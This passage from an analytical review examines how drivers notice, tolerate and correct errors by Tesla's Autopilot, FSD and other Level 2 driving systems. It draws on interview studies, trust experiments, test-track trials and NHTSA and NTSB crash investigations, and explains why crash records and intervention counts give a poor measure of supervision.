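A third driver reacted later to a much larger error. His car turned left at an intersection and ended up in the oncoming lane. He had been ready to brake for crossing traffic, but he and his passenger didn't remark on the wrong lane until the car was in it. A turn into the wrong lane starts out much like a correct one, so even a driver who is watching closely can have little to react to until the error is large.

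Some of these YouTubers attempt a "zero takeovers" challenge, trying to finish a drive without touching the controls. This gives them a reason to let small errors pass, so it is more telling when they correct one. But they also watch unusually closely, because their videos are about the car's mistakes. One kept his hands just above the wheel throughout. Song and Shangguan don't measure how far the cars strayed or count the errors that drivers left alone. Their clips show that people sometimes act on small errors, but not how often.

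### Why owners switch the system off

Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, asked 103 Tesla users whether they switched the automation off, and why. All of them had Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, and 82 percent also had FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving. A computer program counted how often they mentioned each reason. The table lists some of the reasons, grouped by what seems to be the main concern.

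| Reason for switching the system off | Main concern | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Driver expects the car to fail | Danger | 138 |
| Car steers toward adjacent traffic | Danger | 11 |
| Passengers feel uneasy | Discomfort | 28 |
| Car doesn't drive like a human | Discomfort | 22 |
| Other road users may get confused or angry | Embarrassment | 12 |
| Driver feels embarrassed | Embarrassment | 2 |
| Driver feels frustrated or stressed | Annoyance | 17 |
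| Car takes the wrong route | Delay | 15 |
| Car creeps at intersections | Delay | 6 |

Danger was by far the most common reason for taking over, though that category also includes people who took over because they felt uncomfortable. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary. One participant's passenger said after a takeover that the car would have made the turn, "but it looked scary".

Other participants switched the system off even though they didn't feel threatened. One said they usually took over because they were concerned about how other drivers would feel when the car crept forward. Another blamed most of their takeovers on navigation. A third said FSD Beta was annoying to use but not unsafe.

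The counts are only a rough guide to how common each reason is. The program recorded a mention when a word for the reason and a word for switching off appeared within ten words of each other. Nordhoff kept a category only if at least five people had brought it up, yet the program found just two mentions of embarrassment, so it must have missed some. It may also have overcounted mentions of various kinds of turns, which had the highest count in the study (186), because people also talk about "turning off" the system.

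The interviews still count against the 2017 hypothesis, because drivers who overlooked lesser errors wouldn't switch the system off for hesitating at a stop sign. However, an error that causes little danger can be easy to see. For example, a car that stops for no reason at an empty roundabout is doing something very different from what its driver expects. None of Nordhoff's 35 categories is specifically about a slow, slight drift within the lane, the kind of error that people seem to miss or tolerate in simulator studies. Drivers who didn't notice such an error couldn't have reported it in an interview.

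These participants were also unusually alert to errors. They were early adopters, 91 percent of them men, and Tesla had warned FSD Beta users by email that the system might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

Drivers also noticed "phantom braking", an error in which the car brakes suddenly for no reason, although it seldom hurt anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated complaints that Teslas had slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in their lane. It closed the investigation partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

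Phantom braking is a lesser error if size is measured by danger, but not if it is measured by how far the car departs from correct driving. One of Nordhoff's participants described a car dropping from 80 to about 40 miles per hour almost instantly on an open highway. Nothing hit the car, but the participant didn't use the system for about a month afterward.

### Trust and use outside the laboratory

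*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports how much the same 103 people trusted Autopilot and FSD Beta. Ninety-three percent trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it. Only 42 percent trusted FSD Beta, and 36 percent distrusted it. Yet they reported using FSD Beta slightly more often than Autopilot (4.50 compared with 4.11 on a scale where 5 means at least five times a week).

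People may use a system they distrust because they enjoy testing it, or because it works on city streets where the other system doesn't. How often they switch it on also doesn't show how closely they watch it. On highways, one participant kept their hands on the wheel only "to appease the system", because Autopilot's mistakes there were slow enough to catch in time. Godthelp's drivers likewise tolerated errors in their own steering while they had time to correct them. Relying on catching mistakes in time works only as long as the driver is watching and the next mistake is no faster than the previous ones.

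*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) measured how trust changes when people first encounter such errors on the road. In the study, 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry drove Level 2 cars made by Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo. Before and after driving, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the cars to handle 12 situations.

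The cars occasionally strayed out of their lane in tight curves, and most participants experienced this. Participants' trust in the cars' handling of highway curves fell from 3.63 to 2.81, while their trust in ordinary highway driving, which the cars did well, rose from 4.21 to 4.62. The drive improved what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, because participants distinguished more sharply between what the cars could and couldn't do.

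But trust that the car would brake for a deer also fell, from 2.69 to 2.20, although nobody met a deer. An expert in the passenger seat had explained how each car worked, which may have lowered expectations in general. If the same influence lowered trust in curves by half a point, the straying itself accounts for only about a third of a point. Walker and colleagues didn't record how far the cars strayed, so we can't tell from their study whether people who saw a larger error lost more trust.

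### Doing nothing when the car is right

A driver who doesn't intervene when the car does something alarming may have missed an error, or the car may not have made one. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to a sudden but correct maneuver. Their 36 participants spent about two hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, mostly at Level 3, but was actually steered by an experimenter in the back seat.

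They then moved to a test track, where the car followed another vehicle at about 45 mph. When a cardboard box came into view about four seconds ahead, the car either stopped in front of it or swerved around it. Both maneuvers were firm but much gentler than an emergency stop.

Only two of the 34 people with usable video took over. Eleven, including those two, reached for the steering wheel. Most were paying attention, since 22, including the two who took over, were looking at the road ahead just before the maneuver began.

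Few participants intervened, though the sample was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent. Those who didn't intervene weren't failing to correct an error, because the car avoided the box and people in a Level 3 car don't have to supervise it. Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system, but they didn't ask for trust ratings. Participants also knew that the person behind them had a second set of controls and could step in, so some may have been trusting that person instead of the car.

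Someone who has seen a car avoid a box has good reason to wait the next time, but may then wait too long, as Victor's drivers did on the Swedish test track. Britten and colleagues recommend testing how this experience affects drivers who must later avoid an obstacle themselves at Level 2.

### Warnings half a second before the line

A warning could help drivers who have let an error grow, if it came early enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in China. The cars warned the driver only 0.47 to 0.79 seconds before leaving their lane in a bend, and they stopped steering to stay in the lane as soon as they gave the warning. Even the attentive drivers in the Leeds simulator took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the most severe of the repeated failures.

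The cars never issued a takeover request, so Li and colleagues treated the lane-departure warnings as requests. They conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds for a takeover that involves steering, which is the sum of the shortest warning time, 0.47 seconds, and an average of 1.40 seconds from tests with obstacles. However, nobody took over in the bends, because there was enough room to let the cars drift. In the obstacle tests, if the car neither reacted nor gave a warning, the drivers had instructions to wait until a collision was at most two seconds away. The 1.87 seconds therefore partly reflects these instructions and is a poor measure of how quickly people can react.

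In a bend with a radius of 500 meters, one car's front wheel stayed at least 50 centimeters from the left-hand line at 90 km/h. At 110 km/h it drifted to within 8 centimeters of the line before the car steered back, without any warning. At 120 km/h the car left the lane as soon as it entered the bend.

The near miss at 110 km/h was a smaller error, since the car stayed in its lane and corrected itself, but it was the best sign a driver would get that the car was close to its limit. A driver who noticed it would have good reason to trust the car less in bends, while one who overlooked it, or dismissed it because nothing happened, might take the next bend slightly faster.

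Li and colleagues based their tests on two real crashes in 2022. In one, a Level 2 car took a highway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering control switched off 2.4 seconds before the crash, and the car was leaving its lane about 0.65 seconds later. The car gave no warning of either. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before hitting the guardrail. Hardly anyone could have reacted to the steering failure in time to keep the car in its lane. The driver's better chance was to notice earlier that the car wasn't slowing down for the exit.

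In the other crash, the car approached roadworks on a straight, well-lit expressway. Ten seconds before the collision, it was still 250 meters away from the cones, signs and a work vehicle with its lights on. The car gave no warning. The driver had plenty of time to react but took over only 1.5 seconds before the collision, just as late as in the first crash.

### An error the driver had corrected before

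In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, a software engineer, died. According to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020), he had reported that Autopilot had steered toward the same area on earlier trips, and data from the car showed that he had corrected it. ABC7 News also reports that this happened several times and that he had to take control to stay in his lane.

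The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) that Autopilot had steered the car into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane. The driver did not correct the steering or try to avoid the barrier, most likely because a game on his phone had distracted him. The phone's records show the game was active on his way to work every morning that week.

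The car gave no alert. In its last five seconds it sped up from about 63 to 71 mph, which an attentive driver might have felt. It didn't detect his hands on the wheel during the last six seconds, but on that road it would have given its first reminder only after three minutes without detecting them.

This driver had already thought the error serious enough to report, and he knew where to expect it. If the car strayed about as far on the earlier trips, the size of the error can't explain why he corrected it then but not on the day he died. He was probably paying less attention that day. He also kept using Autopilot on a stretch of road where he knew it went wrong, perhaps because he knew how to deal with it, but that required him to be looking at the road every time.

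### Visible hazards and late reactions

The largest official review of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot is NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, they could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for less than two seconds in only eight.

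In 135 incidents, investigators could also identify how the driver responded. In 82 percent of these, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver didn't steer or steered less than a second before impact. These drivers had all passed Tesla's attention checks.

These crashes seem to contradict the 2017 hypothesis, because failing to react to a stopped truck is a very large error if size is measured by danger. But many of the drivers may not have been looking, and the figures don't separate them from drivers who saw the hazard and expected the car to deal with it, like those in Victor's study.

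The review also found a reason drivers might leave small errors uncorrected even when they notice them. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted. The systems from other carmakers that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed. A Tesla driver who wanted to move the car 20 centimeters to the left therefore had to overcome that resistance and then switch the steering back on, so leaving such a small error uncorrected is weak evidence that the driver trusted the system.

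Correcting the steering could also be dangerous. In 55 of the crashes that investigators studied in detail, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Some drivers may have been correcting a small error, but others may have turned the wheel by accident.

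### Errors that leave no record

Crash files include only the occasions when supervision failed. Suppose cars fail to detect an obstacle 1,000 times, and drivers brake in time on 990 of those occasions. Of the ten drivers who crash, eight brake too late or not at all. They make up 80 percent of the drivers in the crash file, but less than 1 percent of all the drivers. If drivers braked in time on only 500 occasions, and 400 of the other 500 braked too late or not at all, the figure from the crash file would still be 80 percent. The 82 percent in NHTSA's review is therefore compatible with both very good and very bad supervision.

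Small errors are especially likely to go unrecorded. There is no crash to report if the driver corrects a drift, or ignores it and the car steers back by itself. The corrections on earlier trips in Mountain View became public only because the driver later died at the same spot.

Even the record of crashes is incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data automatically from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve airbags. Interviews and complaints have the opposite bias, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. These biases help explain why many drivers in crash files missed obvious hazards while many drivers in interviews objected to minor faults, and both accounts could be accurate for the same people.

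Official findings from 2026 concern newer software but have the same gap. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas. It describes the problem as Full Self-Driving failing to detect that poor visibility had impaired it and failing to warn the driver appropriately. The driver would experience this as a silent failure. The Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) mentions an investigation into 58 incidents involving traffic violations.

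A crash with the system in use isn't always the system's error. The same article describes a Tesla in Texas that ran into a house and killed a woman inside, but federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

Other recent records contain even less information about what drivers did. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes and similar gaps in the federal records. Without knowing how long a car had been stopped or whether its driver tried to move it, nobody can tell whether the driver overlooked the error or had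 no time to correct it.

Counting interventions per mile would at least include successful corrections, but it doesn't measure how well people supervise. Suppose a car makes 20 errors in 1,000 miles and its driver intervenes to correct ten of them. After a software update, the driver intervenes only six times in the same distance. The car may now make 12 errors, of which the driver still corrects half. Or it may still make 20, of which the driver now corrects only 30 percent because the car feels smoother. The driver is safer than before in the first case but not in the second, and researchers would need a record of the uncorrected errors to tell which had happened.
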